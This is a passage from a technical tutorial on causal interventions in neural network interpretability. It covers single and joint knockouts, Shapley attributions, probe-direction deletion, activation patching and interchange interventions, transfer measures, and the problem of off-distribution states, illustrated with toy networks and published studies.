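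The average doesn't show whether two units are substitutes or are both needed. Suppose the network instead needed both a and b to answer better than chance. Whichever unit was restored second would then get all the credit, so each would again average 0.25, the same as in a pair of perfect substitutes. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a version of this for two models with identical responses, each of which receives half the credit although either could be removed. The pairwise interaction distinguishes the two cases, since it is +50 points when the units are substitutes and −50 when both are needed.

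*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that silencing two related features together in a model of cell biology typically had 0.74 times the summed effect of silencing each one separately. None of 20 pairs exceeded the sum. The paper presents this as redundancy, and the features may well overlap. But two features that are successive steps in a single pathway would also fall short of the sum, because silencing either one already stops the pathway. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't show that either feature can stand in for the other.

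Exact Shapley values for n units require a run for each of the 2^n subsets, or 65,536 runs for 16 units. At one second per run, 16 units take about 18 hours and 36 units take more than 2,000 years. For all but very small networks, researchers sample random orders instead and accept some error in the ranking.

### A network that plays *Space Invaders*

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and joint knockouts in a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game *Space Invaders*. An evolutionary algorithm built the network by adding and removing connections and adjusting weights. The network averaged only 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person, but this was high enough to measure the damage from knockouts.

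Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced every neuron and cut every connection, one at a time. Silencing neuron 0, which removed all 11 of its connections, made almost no difference to the player. But cutting just one of those connections, the loop from neuron 0 back to itself, crippled the player and did more damage than any other single cut.

The wiring explains the paradox. Input neuron −4 excites neuron 0, the output for "do nothing", and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and outcompetes the other outputs, so the player keeps doing nothing and gets shot. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well removes the excitation, and the score recovers. Neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when a second injury reverses the damage done by the first, and they first described it in cats.

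Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 ranked as the most important neuron and its self-loop as the most important connection, while the connection from neuron −4 had a large negative value. The ranking of the connections fits the mechanism well. The ranking of neuron 0 is harder to explain, because silencing the neuron always removes the loop and the excitation together, and they attribute its importance to the loop without separating the two. Their search for interactions between pairs of connections was rougher, with 100 random orders instead of 1,000 and an arbitrary cut-off for which pairs counted.

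In a follow-up study, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) tested whether a unit's activity gives even a rough indication of its contribution. They trained a 36-unit recurrent network to continue a chaotic signal and computed a Shapley value for each unit at every time step. Unit 32 was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it contributed a lot to the output. Units with very similar activity made very different contributions.

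Quiet units can matter partly because the output layer multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, so a large weight can turn a faint signal into a strong one. The rest of the effect comes from the recurrent connections, because removing a unit also changes what the other units do. A researcher who skipped the quiet units to save time would have missed unit 32.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* that redundancy depends on how a network was trained. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and in some of them they penalised large weights, which is a form of regularisation. Removing the 40 most important neurons reduced the regularised networks to chance, but the others still classified 50% of the digits correctly. The penalty had made the regularised networks rely on a few neurons, so they are easier to study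 with knockouts but also easier to break.

### Bottlenecks that look like specialists

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a large effect. Suppose a unit m passes x on to a, b and c. Silencing m destroys the answer, but it would do the same in any other task that used x. A researcher who tested only this task might wrongly conclude that m computes the answer.

Dixit and colleagues found a component like this in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose layers each contain eight alternative subnetworks, called experts. One expert in an early layer contributed heavily to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing all the other experts in its layer caused no significant drop. If the researchers had tested only arithmetic, they could easily have concluded that the expert specialized in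 arithmetic.

Even testing several behaviours can give a misleading picture of a component's function. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an earlier experiment by Jonas and Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors, when disabled, stopped only one game, although they carry out simple general functions. Jonas and Kording called the lesion results "grossly misleading". A selective effect shows that one behaviour depends on a component more than the other behaviours tested do, but not that the component's function is specific to that behaviour.

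### Deleting a direction

When information is spread over many units, researchers often delete the direction a probe reads instead of silencing a single unit. If accuracy doesn't drop, they may conclude that the network doesn't need the information.

Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that information may remain in the hidden state after the copy a probe reads is deleted. Suppose the hidden state holds the same bit y twice, as (y, y), and the probe happens to read the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second. The network's accuracy is unchanged if it reads the second copy and collapses if it reads the first. Either way, the researcher hasn't tested whether the network can perform the task without y, because y is still available.

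Jiang checked this in small four-layer networks of five types, trained on running parity, on tracking permutations of three objects, and on counting how deeply brackets are nested. When Jiang deleted one direction and fitted a new probe, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 trained networks. In one parity network, accuracy rose from 0.987 to 0.988. Such redundancy may explain some of the null results in the literature, including the one from the recurrent decision network.

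A better test is to repeat the deletion. Jiang fitted a probe, deleted its direction, fitted another probe to what remained, and continued until no linear probe beat chance or he had deleted 100 of the 128 directions. As a control, he deleted the same number of random directions. On parity and permutations, deleting a single probe direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made the directions look irrelevant. The networks had in fact relied heavily on them, since the repeated deletions removed between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, while the random deletions removed at most 4%.

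The results on the bracket task were less clear, because deleting 100 random directions already removed between 31% and 64% of above-chance accuracy. When only 32 directions were deleted, the transformer still lost far more from deleting the probe directions (83%) than random ones (4%). The LSTM, a type of recurrent network, already lost 28% from the random deletions, so the evidence for it is weaker.

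Even on parity, the test often did not meet its own standard. The LSTMs lost 97% of their above-chance accuracy, but a new probe could still read the parity correctly 86% of the time. The loss of accuracy therefore can't be explained simply by the parity disappearing from the layer. The rest of the network may have been unable to use it in the form that remained.

In one parity network, by contrast, a new probe was close to chance (51.4%) after 23 deletions, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The deletions were in the last layer, so the answer must still have passed through it, presumably in a nonlinear form that a linear probe cannot read. Jiang acknowledges that the method removes only what linear probes can find. It also can't show where the computation happens, since the network may use a quantity in directions that only partly overlap with the deleted ones.

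### Neurons or groups of neurons

Many researchers had also given up on single neurons because a neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Removing such a neuron would disturb several functions at once. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture was mostly wrong. For example, a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars turned out to respond to V-shapes. Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". By his estimate, about 90% of the poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

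Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports the worry that a partial account of a neuron is much easier to get than a complete one, and that neurons may do something different in combination. The numbers also caused some confusion. Cammarata's earlier project had explained only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but the commentator thezvi noted that this figure is not comparable with the new 90%. In a new sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, Cammarata estimated that about 70% had one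 main meaning.

The more useful evidence for knockouts is how many neurons a behaviour needs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough for Llama 3.1 8B to make verbs agree with their subjects. Setting all the other neurons to their averages left the model's preference for the right verb almost intact, while setting these 200 to their averages nearly abolished it. Shilov and colleagues searched for such groups without choosing the behaviours first. Their groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most prompts remain unexplained, though this may be partly due to the search method.

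A neuron can have one clear meaning and still be dispensable. All six of the "an" neurons push towards words that begin with a vowel, and the model can lose any one of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found something similar for facts in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, but making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

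The groups of redundant neurons may also grow with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each word or word fragment to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. If much of that growth is redundancy, single knockouts will miss more in larger models, however readable each neuron is.

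## Substituting activity recorded on another input

A knockout can show that a network needs a unit, but gives little idea of what the unit's activity stands for. Substitution tests a more specific claim. If a unit carries the running parity, giving it the value it had on a sequence with the opposite parity should reverse the answer. Giving it the value from a different sequence with the same parity should change nothing. The procedure is:

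1. Choose a base input and a donor input, and write down the answer that the hypothesis predicts.
2. Run the network on the donor and save the units' values at every step.
3. Run the network on the base. At the chosen steps, overwrite the chosen units with their saved donor values.
4. Let the rest of the network compute as usual from the overwritten values.
5. Compare the output with the prediction.

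In Pearl's notation, step 3 is do(h_i(t) = h_i^donor(t)) for each chosen unit i and step t. Researchers also call this operation activation patching, a state swap or an interchange intervention. A knockout with resampled values is the same operation with a random donor, so the researcher can predict only that performance will get worse. Choosing the donor carefully lets the researcher predict which answer the network will give instead.

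### Interchange interventions

These predictions rest on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) traces the interchange intervention to papers that Geiger and co-workers published in 2020 and 2021. The researcher first writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and assigns a set of units to each. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two outputs agree.

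Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y1), then whether the second does (Y2), and then whether Y1 and Y2 are equal. They built a small network by hand in which four units represent Y1 and another four represent Y2.

Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. The donor is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, where only the second pair matches, so its answer is also False. Copying the four Y2 units from the donor into the base run should make both variables true and change the answer to True, which is what the network outputs. Neither input gives this answer by itself, so the network can't simply be reproducing the donor's answer.

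Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If the donor is always the same as the base, it equals ordinary accuracy. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and donor for each variable. The handmade network agrees with the algorithm on all of them, and also on all 531,441 combinations in which Y1 and Y2 come from two separate donors.

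A unit that has no effect on the output still scores above zero on this measure. In the three-unit network, where y = a + 0.5b + 0c, suppose the hypothesis is that c supplies the bit x to the answer. Half of all base and donor pairs have the same x, and for those the hypothesis correctly predicts no change, so c scores 50%. A separate score for the pairs where the hypothesis predicts a new answer is more informative, because c scores zero on those.

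The method also works for variables spread across many units. The researcher rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates, replaces some of them with their values from another input, and converts the result back to unit values.

### One step, every step or the whole state

In a recurrent network, the researcher also has to decide how long to keep overwriting. A one-step swap sets the unit once and then lets it follow its own equation again. A sustained swap overwrites it at every step with the donor's trajectory. A network of two units shows how much this matters. At each step, both units take the mean of their previous values:

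a(t) = b(t) = ½[a(t−1) + b(t−1)]

Both units stay at +1 throughout the base run and at −1 throughout the donor run. The table shows the base run when, from step 1 onward, the researcher overwrites unit a with its donor value.

| Step | One-step swap: a | One-step swap: b | Sustained swap: a | Sustained swap: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
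| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

After the one-step swap, both units move to 0, halfway between their values, and stay there. Under the sustained swap, b halves its remaining distance to −1 at every step. The sustained swap also prevents b from moving a back. The two units are interchangeable, so a sustained swap of b would take a to −1 too. A researcher who ran only sustained swaps might therefore conclude that a controls the network, and then conclude the same about b. With one-step swaps, the researcher would attribute half of the effect to each unit.

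One-step swaps are also better than sustained swaps for finding where a network stores something. In the parity network with two units, for example, the first unit carries the parity from step to step and the second only copies it to the output. A one-step swap of the first unit between opposite parities reverses every later answer, while the same swap of the second unit reverses only the current answer. A sustained swap of either unit makes the output follow the donor throughout, so it doesn't distinguish them.

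A whole-state swap overwrites every unit at once. In a recurrent network, a successful swap is weak evidence about how the network computes parity, because the hidden state is its only memory of earlier bits. Suppose the base sequence is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the donor begins 1, 0, 0. If the researcher swaps the whole state after the third bit and then feeds in the base's fourth bit, the network does what it would have done on 1, 0, 0, 1. Any network that solves the task gets that sequence right, so the swap would work whatever method the network used.

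A smaller change at one step can have lasting effects without staying in the same units. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed such a change through a recurrent network trained to predict the motion of two discs bouncing around a square. At one moment they changed the network's 192-number hidden state as if a disc had a different velocity, then let the network predict the next 12 steps with no further observations. They used a map fitted on other examples to translate the requested velocity into a shift along just four directions in the hidden state, rather than copying the change from a donor run.

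After one step, those four directions held only 0.8% to 13.7% of the change, measured by squared length. Chen and Liu predicted where the change had moved by approximating each step of the unaltered run as linear and calculating where the original four directions would go. The predicted directions held 86.9% to 97.4% of the change after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve.

They also tested whether the predicted change still had the right effect on behaviour, by restarting the network at later steps from its unaltered state plus that change and measuring how much of the original intervention's improvement remained. Across nine trained networks and two kinds of scene, the median for each combination was between 74% and 103%, and it exceeded 85% in 17 of the 18. Three LSTMs preserved 89% to 99%, but for these the added change came from the matching altered run. Overwriting the original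 four directions at every step would therefore be a different experiment, because most of the effect has already moved out of them.

### Measuring how far the output moves

The simplest measure of a swap is its transfer, the share of the gap between the base output and the donor output that it crosses:

T = (y_base − y_swap) / (y_base − y_donor)

A transfer of 0 means the output didn't change, and 1 means it reached the donor's output. In the three-unit network, with x = +1 as the base and x = −1 as the donor, the outputs are 1.5 and −1.5, so the gap is 3.

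| Unit swapped | Output | Answer | Transfer | Squared-error version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.5 | donor's | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| b | 0.5 | base's | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| c | 1.5 | base's | 0 | 0 |

Only swapping a flips the answer, but transfer also measures the smaller contribution of b. The three transfers add up to 1, as they always do when the output is a plain sum of the units' contributions. Transfer becomes unstable when the base and donor outputs are nearly equal, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Chen and Liu dealt with a similar problem by scoring only cases in which their original intervention had made a measurable improvement.

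The last column uses a measure from *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), which compares squared errors averaged over many pairs:

R = 1 − mean[(y_swap − y_donor)²] / mean[(y_base − y_donor)²]

For a single pair, R equals 1 − (1 − T)². This makes partial effects look bigger, and the values for a and b no longer add up to 1. It also hides overshooting, since a swap that crosses half of the gap and one that crosses 1.5 times the gap both score 0.75. But squaring has an advantage when there are many pairs, because R is close to 1 only if the outputs land close to the donor's. If half of the swaps cross 50% of the gap and the rest cross 150%, the average transfer is 1, while R is 0.75.

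The study computed R for a two-layer transformer with 8,304 parameters that predicts the next value of the logistic map, x(t+1) = r x(t)(1 − x(t)). The map's behaviour changes from steady to periodic to chaotic as r increases. The base and the donor had the same history of x and differed only in r. The researchers replaced attention's entire output at the last position, one layer at a time. In the second layer this gave an R above 0.99999, so the typical miss was less than about 0.3% of the typical gap. In the first layer R was 0.000151.

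The network's design guarantees part of this result, because the value of r enters as a separate symbol and can reach the prediction only through attention. Attention in at least one layer therefore had to carry it. The swap shows which layer did so in this network, but in some other copies, trained from different random starting points, the value passed mainly through the other layer.

The researchers then blocked attention from the x positions to r in the second layer while the network generated long sequences from its own predictions. For values of r outside the training range, the distance between the generated and correct values rose from 0.035 to 0.606, and the two period doublings that a scan had detected disappeared. The network's long-run behaviour therefore also depended on the route that transferred r in a single prediction.

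### Choosing the donor

The base itself is the easiest donor to choose, and substituting its own activity is worth doing first. The output should not change at all, so any difference points to a bug, such as saving the activity in one place and writing it back in another. If the output stays the same, we still learn nothing about the unit.

A second kind of donor has the same value of the variable under test but differs in other ways. If the hypothesis is right and complete, this swap should also change nothing. In practice it often changes something, and the size of the change shows how much of the effect comes from other differences between the two runs. For the main test, the donor should differ from the base in only one variable. In the base-digit study, for example, Darade and Thorat changed N, B and D separately and so found that only D travelled along the route they were testing.

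Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, used several kinds of donor on looped transformers, which pass their hidden states through the same few layers repeatedly. Given a starting entity and a list of relations in an artificial graph, the models had to output the entity reached by following the relations in order. Training covered chains of up to 11 relations.

In their terminology, a cross-example swap takes the donor state from another input, usually on the same pass through the layers. A temporal swap takes it from the same input on a different pass, and a cross-position transplant moves it to another place in the sequence. They also specify whether a swap acts at one point in the stack of layers, at several points during one pass, or on every later pass as well. Each version overwrites a different amount of the computation.

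One of Liang and colleagues' models appeared to keep the current entity at a fixed final position and apply one relation to it on each pass. To test this, they replaced the state at that position with the state from a donor example. If the hypothesis was right, the model should apply the base's next relation to the donor's current entity. It did so in 95.2% of cases at the 14th relation, beyond the range it had trained on, and it never gave the base's own next entity. As in the shapes puzzle, the predicted answer depends on information from both runs, so the model is unlikely to produce it by accident.

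The temporal swaps tested how the model keeps track of its place in the list. On the pass where the model normally applies the sixth relation, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at that relation's position with its state from one to four passes later, after the model had used the relation. The model skipped to the seventh relation in all 58 cases where the predicted answer differed from the normal one. When they gave the fifth relation's position its state from the previous pass, the model applied the fifth relation again, also in 58 of 58 cases. The state at each relation's position therefore affects whether the model treats that relation as already used.

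A second model passed the current entity along the sequence, from one relation's position to the next. Liang and colleagues took activity from donor inputs with a different starting entity but the same relations, and used it to overwrite the fifth position at every pass from the third to the last. The final answer followed the donor's entity in 73.4% of examples and stayed with the original in 12.5%. The intact model was right only 85.9% of the time, which left limited room for a higher score.

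They then overwrote the twelfth position and looked at the thirteenth. The probability of the original entity fell from 0.745 to 0.038, but it also fell to 0.344 with a donor that had reached the same entity by a different path, so more than half of the drop could have come from general disruption or from other differences between the runs. The rise in the predicted entity's probability is better evidence, because general damage wouldn't move probability to one particular wrong answer. That probability reached 0.320, while donor entities normally had probabilities well under 0.01 at these positions.

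### Is a whole-state swap bound to work?

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) raise an objection to one of their own experiments in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave the language model Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and let it write out its reasoning. When the model was about to name candidate B, they replaced its layer 20 state with the state from just before it named a different candidate, C, elsewhere in the same text. The model named C next in 70.0% of cases.

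Han and colleagues point out that a state recorded just before a word must contain whatever the later layers need to produce that word, so a successful swap is "close to expected". The swap could work equally well whether the model had a separate internal variable for the next candidate or a mix of features that happened to lead to the right word.

Their controls rule out some simpler explanations:

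| Replacement state | Next candidate is C | Next candidate is B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 99.8% |
| the same state | 0% | 99.8% |
| from before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| from a random position in the text | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| from before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| original plus noise of matching size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The effect depends on which candidate the donor state was about to produce, not just on the size of the change. A state from a random position also disrupted the model quite often, but seldom made it name C. These controls don't show that the candidate's identity is separate from everything else in the state, and Han and colleagues don't claim that it is.

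The swap had little effect on the model's final answer, which changed in only 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. Han and colleagues describe this experiment as exploratory and didn't set a threshold beforehand for what would count as no change, so they don't conclude that the final answer is independent of the swapped state. But the result does show that a state can control the next name without controlling the final answer.

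The objection is strongest for a recurrent network's full hidden state, where the swap must succeed because of how the state is defined. It is weaker for a transformer, because the state at one position in one layer is only part of the model's memory. Later positions can still read the original information from elsewhere, so the swap can fail.

A better reply is to divide the state into parts and swap or adjust them separately. Liang and colleagues did this with the relation that looked "used" after a temporal swap. They averaged the difference between relations' states before and after use, which gave one direction for each point in the layers where they intervened. At the 14th relation, inserting the "used" state reduced accuracy to 9.4%. Adding the average difference to that state restored accuracy to 93.8%, the intact model's level, while adding a random direction of the same length left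 it at 9.4%. They had estimated the difference only on the 5th to 11th relations, so it also worked outside that range.

In the model that passes the entity along the sequence, the donor's age also mattered. The entity reached after two relations was copied to later positions for a single pass. When the donor state was recorded soon after the model had computed the entity, the model could apply the next relation to it, with a score of 0.650 for the predicted result. With a state recorded five passes later, the score fell to 0.038, although the model's output layer could still decode the correct entity from that state 96.9% of the time. Adding the average difference between new and old states raised the score to 0.698. A substitution may therefore fail because the donor was recorded at the wrong time, even if it contained the right information.

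### Swaps along a chain of hidden reasoning

Swaps at successive positions can show when a network uses an intermediate result. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer transformer that produces six hidden vectors, called latent thoughts, in place of written reasoning. The model receives three numbers and has to compute

s2 = x1 × x2 + 1, then s3 = s2 × x3 + 1,

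keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, s2 is 13 and the answer is 16. The intermediate result s2 was readable at all six latent thoughts, and a linear probe recovered it almost perfectly.

To find out where the model used s2, Liang and Pan chose donors with the same x3 but a different s2. For the base 3, 4, 5, one such donor is 2, 4, 5, which gives an s2 of 9 and an answer of 46. They replaced the whole state at one position at a time and counted how often the model switched to the donor's answer. It did so in 90.1% of cases at the marker that opens the latent thoughts, 80.1% at the first thought and 71.5% at the second. By the fifth thought the rate was 0.5%, and at the sixth it was zero. Swaps at these later thoughts had almost no effect, although a probe would have suggested that they should work.

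Liang and Pan also recorded how often a swap changed the answer at all. At the second thought, 91.0% of swaps changed the answer but only 71.5% produced the donor's, so about a fifth of swaps led to some other number. Counting every changed answer as a success would have overstated how reliably the swap transferred s2.

Two inputs with different values of s2 must also differ in x1 or x2, so the state swapped in from these donors might carry those numbers instead of their combination. A donor such as 2, 6, 5 would help resolve this, because 2 × 6 + 1 is also 13. If the state carries only s2, swapping it in should leave the answer at 16.

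A second experiment worked in the opposite direction. Liang and Pan changed one input so that the model gave wrong answers, then restored states from the correct run. They measured the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

lift = (accuracy with the swap − accuracy without it) / (accuracy on correct inputs − accuracy without the swap)

When x2 was wrong, restoring the state at the opening marker after the second layer recovered all of the lost accuracy. Restoring it at the first thought recovered about 80%, and restoring it at the late thoughts recovered nothing. When x3 was wrong, restoring the state at any latent thought didn't help, but restoring it at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of the lost accuracy. The model therefore seems to compute s2 early and bring in x3 separately at the end. Lift is based on accuracy, so it misses the same changes that accuracy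 misses in a knockout.

### Why knockouts and swaps disagree

Liang and Pan also ran knockouts on the same model, which identified partly different positions. They stopped the answer position from attending to the opening marker, the latent thoughts and the closing marker, which reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Then they restored attention to one position at a time.

| Position | Swap produces the donor's answer | Accuracy with only this position open |
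|---|---|---|
| opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| first thought | 80.1% | 87% |
| second thought | 71.5% | 97% |
| fifth thought | 0.5% | 47% |
| sixth thought | 0% | 28% |
| closing marker | 0% | 4% |

The opening marker has the largest effect in the swaps and almost none in the knockouts, probably because the model computes s2 there and passes it to the latent thoughts, and the answer position then reads it from them. Swapping the marker changes every later copy, but the answer position can't get much from the marker directly. By contrast, the fifth thought holds enough information for the model to answer correctly almost half the time, but swapping it changes little because the earlier thoughts still supply the original s2.

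The two methods can disagree even without any such chain of copies. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves this for a network whose output is a sum of separate contributions. Let c_i(x) be the amount that component i adds to the output on input x. The two interventions change the output by different quantities:

- swapping component i: c_i(donor) − c_i(base)
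- removing component i: −c_i(base)

The effect of swapping in a component's activity from another input depends on how that activity differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removing the component depends only on its activity on the base input. Either effect can therefore be larger than the other.

For example, suppose the output is u + v and its sign is the answer. On the base input, u and v are both −0.5, so the output is −1. On the donor input, both are +1, so the output is 2. Replacing either base value with its donor value gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Removing either one gives −0.5, which doesn't. A researcher would correctly conclude from swaps alone that each component is enough to change the answer, and from knockouts alone that each is dispensable. The paper constructs the same pattern for any number of components greater than one.

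If a unit holds a constant offset that the readout relies on, zeroing it may ruin the answer, but swapping in its value from another input does nothing because the value is the same.

Using the mean instead of zero removes that problem, but knockouts and swaps still have effects of different sizes. If a unit takes two values equally often, its mean lies halfway between them, so swapping one value for the other moves the unit twice as far as a mean knockout does. That is why swapping the activity of unit a flips the three-unit network's answer, although silencing the unit doesn't.

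The paper also links redundancy to swaps with a transfer above 1, where the output overshoots the donor's. Its example doesn't show this, because swapping one of n identical components moves the output only 1/n of the way to the donor's. In an additive network the transfers of all the parts add up to 1, so one part can exceed 1 only if the others have a negative total, meaning that together they normally work against it. Suppose y = 1.5u − 0.5v, where units u and v both copy x. The output is 1 for the base x = +1 and −1 for the donor x = −1. Swapping u alone gives −2, a transfer of 1.5, because v is still at its base value and no longer offsets u.

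These formulas assume that changing one component does not affect the others. In a transformer, removing an attention head also changes the input to later parts of the same layer. The paper measured the size of this interaction in 39 ablation set-ups on small trained transformers. The additive model predicted the altered network's behaviour less accurately when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

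A component that compensates for changes in another can hide the effect of a swap, just as it can hide the effect of a knockout. In the network with a dormant backup (a = x, d = x − a, output a + d), suppose the base input is x = +1 and the donor input is x = −1. Swapping a sets it to −1, but d then becomes 2 and the output stays at 1. Swapping d also leaves the output at 1, because d is zero in both runs. Swapping both gives the donor's output of −1.

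## Interventions that create states the network never reaches

In the backup example, a dormant unit hides the effect of a swap. A dormant unit can also create an effect where there is normally none. Suppose units a and b both copy the input x, which is +1 or −1, and a third unit d feeds the output along with b:

d = max(0, b − a − 1), y = b − 3d

On either input, a and b are equal, so b − a − 1 is −1 and d is 0. The output is b, and a contributes nothing to it.

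Substituting a = −1 into a run with x = +1 gives d = 1 and y = −2. The answer flips to the donor's, with a transfer of 1.5. A researcher who had predicted this flip would probably conclude that the network reads the bit from a. Substituting a = +1 into a run with x = −1 has no effect.

| a | b | d | Output | What produces this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | the input x = +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | the input x = −1 |
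| −1 | +1 | 1 | −2 | swapping a when x = +1, or b when x = −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | swapping a when x = −1, or b when x = +1 |

The last two rows are off-distribution states, which are internal states that an intervention creates but ordinary inputs do not. They also make the test of b misleading. Swapping b flips the answer when x = +1 but not when x = −1, because the swap at x = −1 activates d. Swapping either a or b therefore flips the answer for only one of the two values of x, even though the network uses b and not a.

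Zeroing happens to give the right result here, since silencing a changes nothing and silencing b makes the output 0. But knockouts can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. If the formula for d subtracted 0.5 instead of 1, the network would behave exactly as before on both inputs, yet zeroing a when x = +1 would give an output of −0.5.

### Why swapping one unit so often does this

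Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that creating states the network never reaches is nearly unavoidable. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. An intervention that combines the first value of (r, 0) with the second value of (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre.

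They prove that swaps of this kind always stay inside the natural set only if every value of each unit can occur with every combination of values of the others. Units a and b fail this condition completely, because each value of a occurs with only one value of b. When the condition fails, some swaps will leave the natural set, but not necessarily all of them.

Swapping a and b together would avoid the problem, since the result is always a state that some input produces. But it can't show which of the two the network uses, because only states the network never reaches would separate them. A researcher who wants to test single units therefore has to accept some such states and then find out whether they matter.

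Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models, using three common methods. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to a state. The second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the state as a few active features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the coordinates to swap by adjusting them until the swaps give the answers that a hypothesis predicts. All three methods produced states that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

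### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some departures from the natural states can't affect the answer. If the next weights W cancel a change v to the state h, so that W(h + v) = Wh, the rest of the network computes the same result. In the three-unit network of the earlier sections, no change to unit c affects the output, because c's output weight is zero. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless, and use "pernicious" for divergence that activates hidden pathways, which are units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs but influence the output after an intervention.

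The main example is a small network that adds up three units and outputs "class A" if the total is positive. Both natural class B states give a total of zero. Adding the average difference between the classes flips both to class A, but a hidden pathway explains only one of the flips. In that case the total rises to 0.5, entirely through a unit that is inactive in every natural state of either class. In the other case the total rises to 0.25, through a unit that is also active in one of the natural class A states.

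As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest point between natural class A states. Both flips then disappear. They take this to confirm that the effect came from the divergence. The example doesn't quite support that, because the midpoint between the two natural class A states also gives a total of zero. The correction would reject an ordinary average of class A states.

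A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a context signal. After the intervention, the first class B state gives the expected answer, A, when the signal is below 0.75, and C when it is above. Natural states produce C only when the signal exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only weak signals would record a success and miss this change in behaviour. Testing more contexts helps, but it is impossible to test every one.

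Whether a divergence undermines a result depends on the claim. Swapping a shows that setting a to −1 can make the network answer "negative", but not that the network normally uses a to determine its answer.

For methods that learn their directions, Grant and colleagues propose an extra penalty during training. For each swap, they average natural states that have the variable values the swapped state should have, and penalise the swapped state's distance from that average. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone instead of on behaviour reduced the gap between the altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, measured by earth mover's distance (roughly how far one cloud of points would have to move to match the other). The share of swaps that gave the predicted answer went from about 99.7% to 99.9%. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small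 amount of the penalty to the usual training also narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy.

Grant and colleagues then tested the learned directions on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, a larger gap during training was associated with lower accuracy on the new classes, and the gap accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This is some evidence that staying close to natural states makes an explanation more general, though only in a simple artificial task. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they say they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. It is also of little use for single neurons, because it works by adjusting the directions to swap, and a neuron's direction is fixed.

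### Recurrent networks

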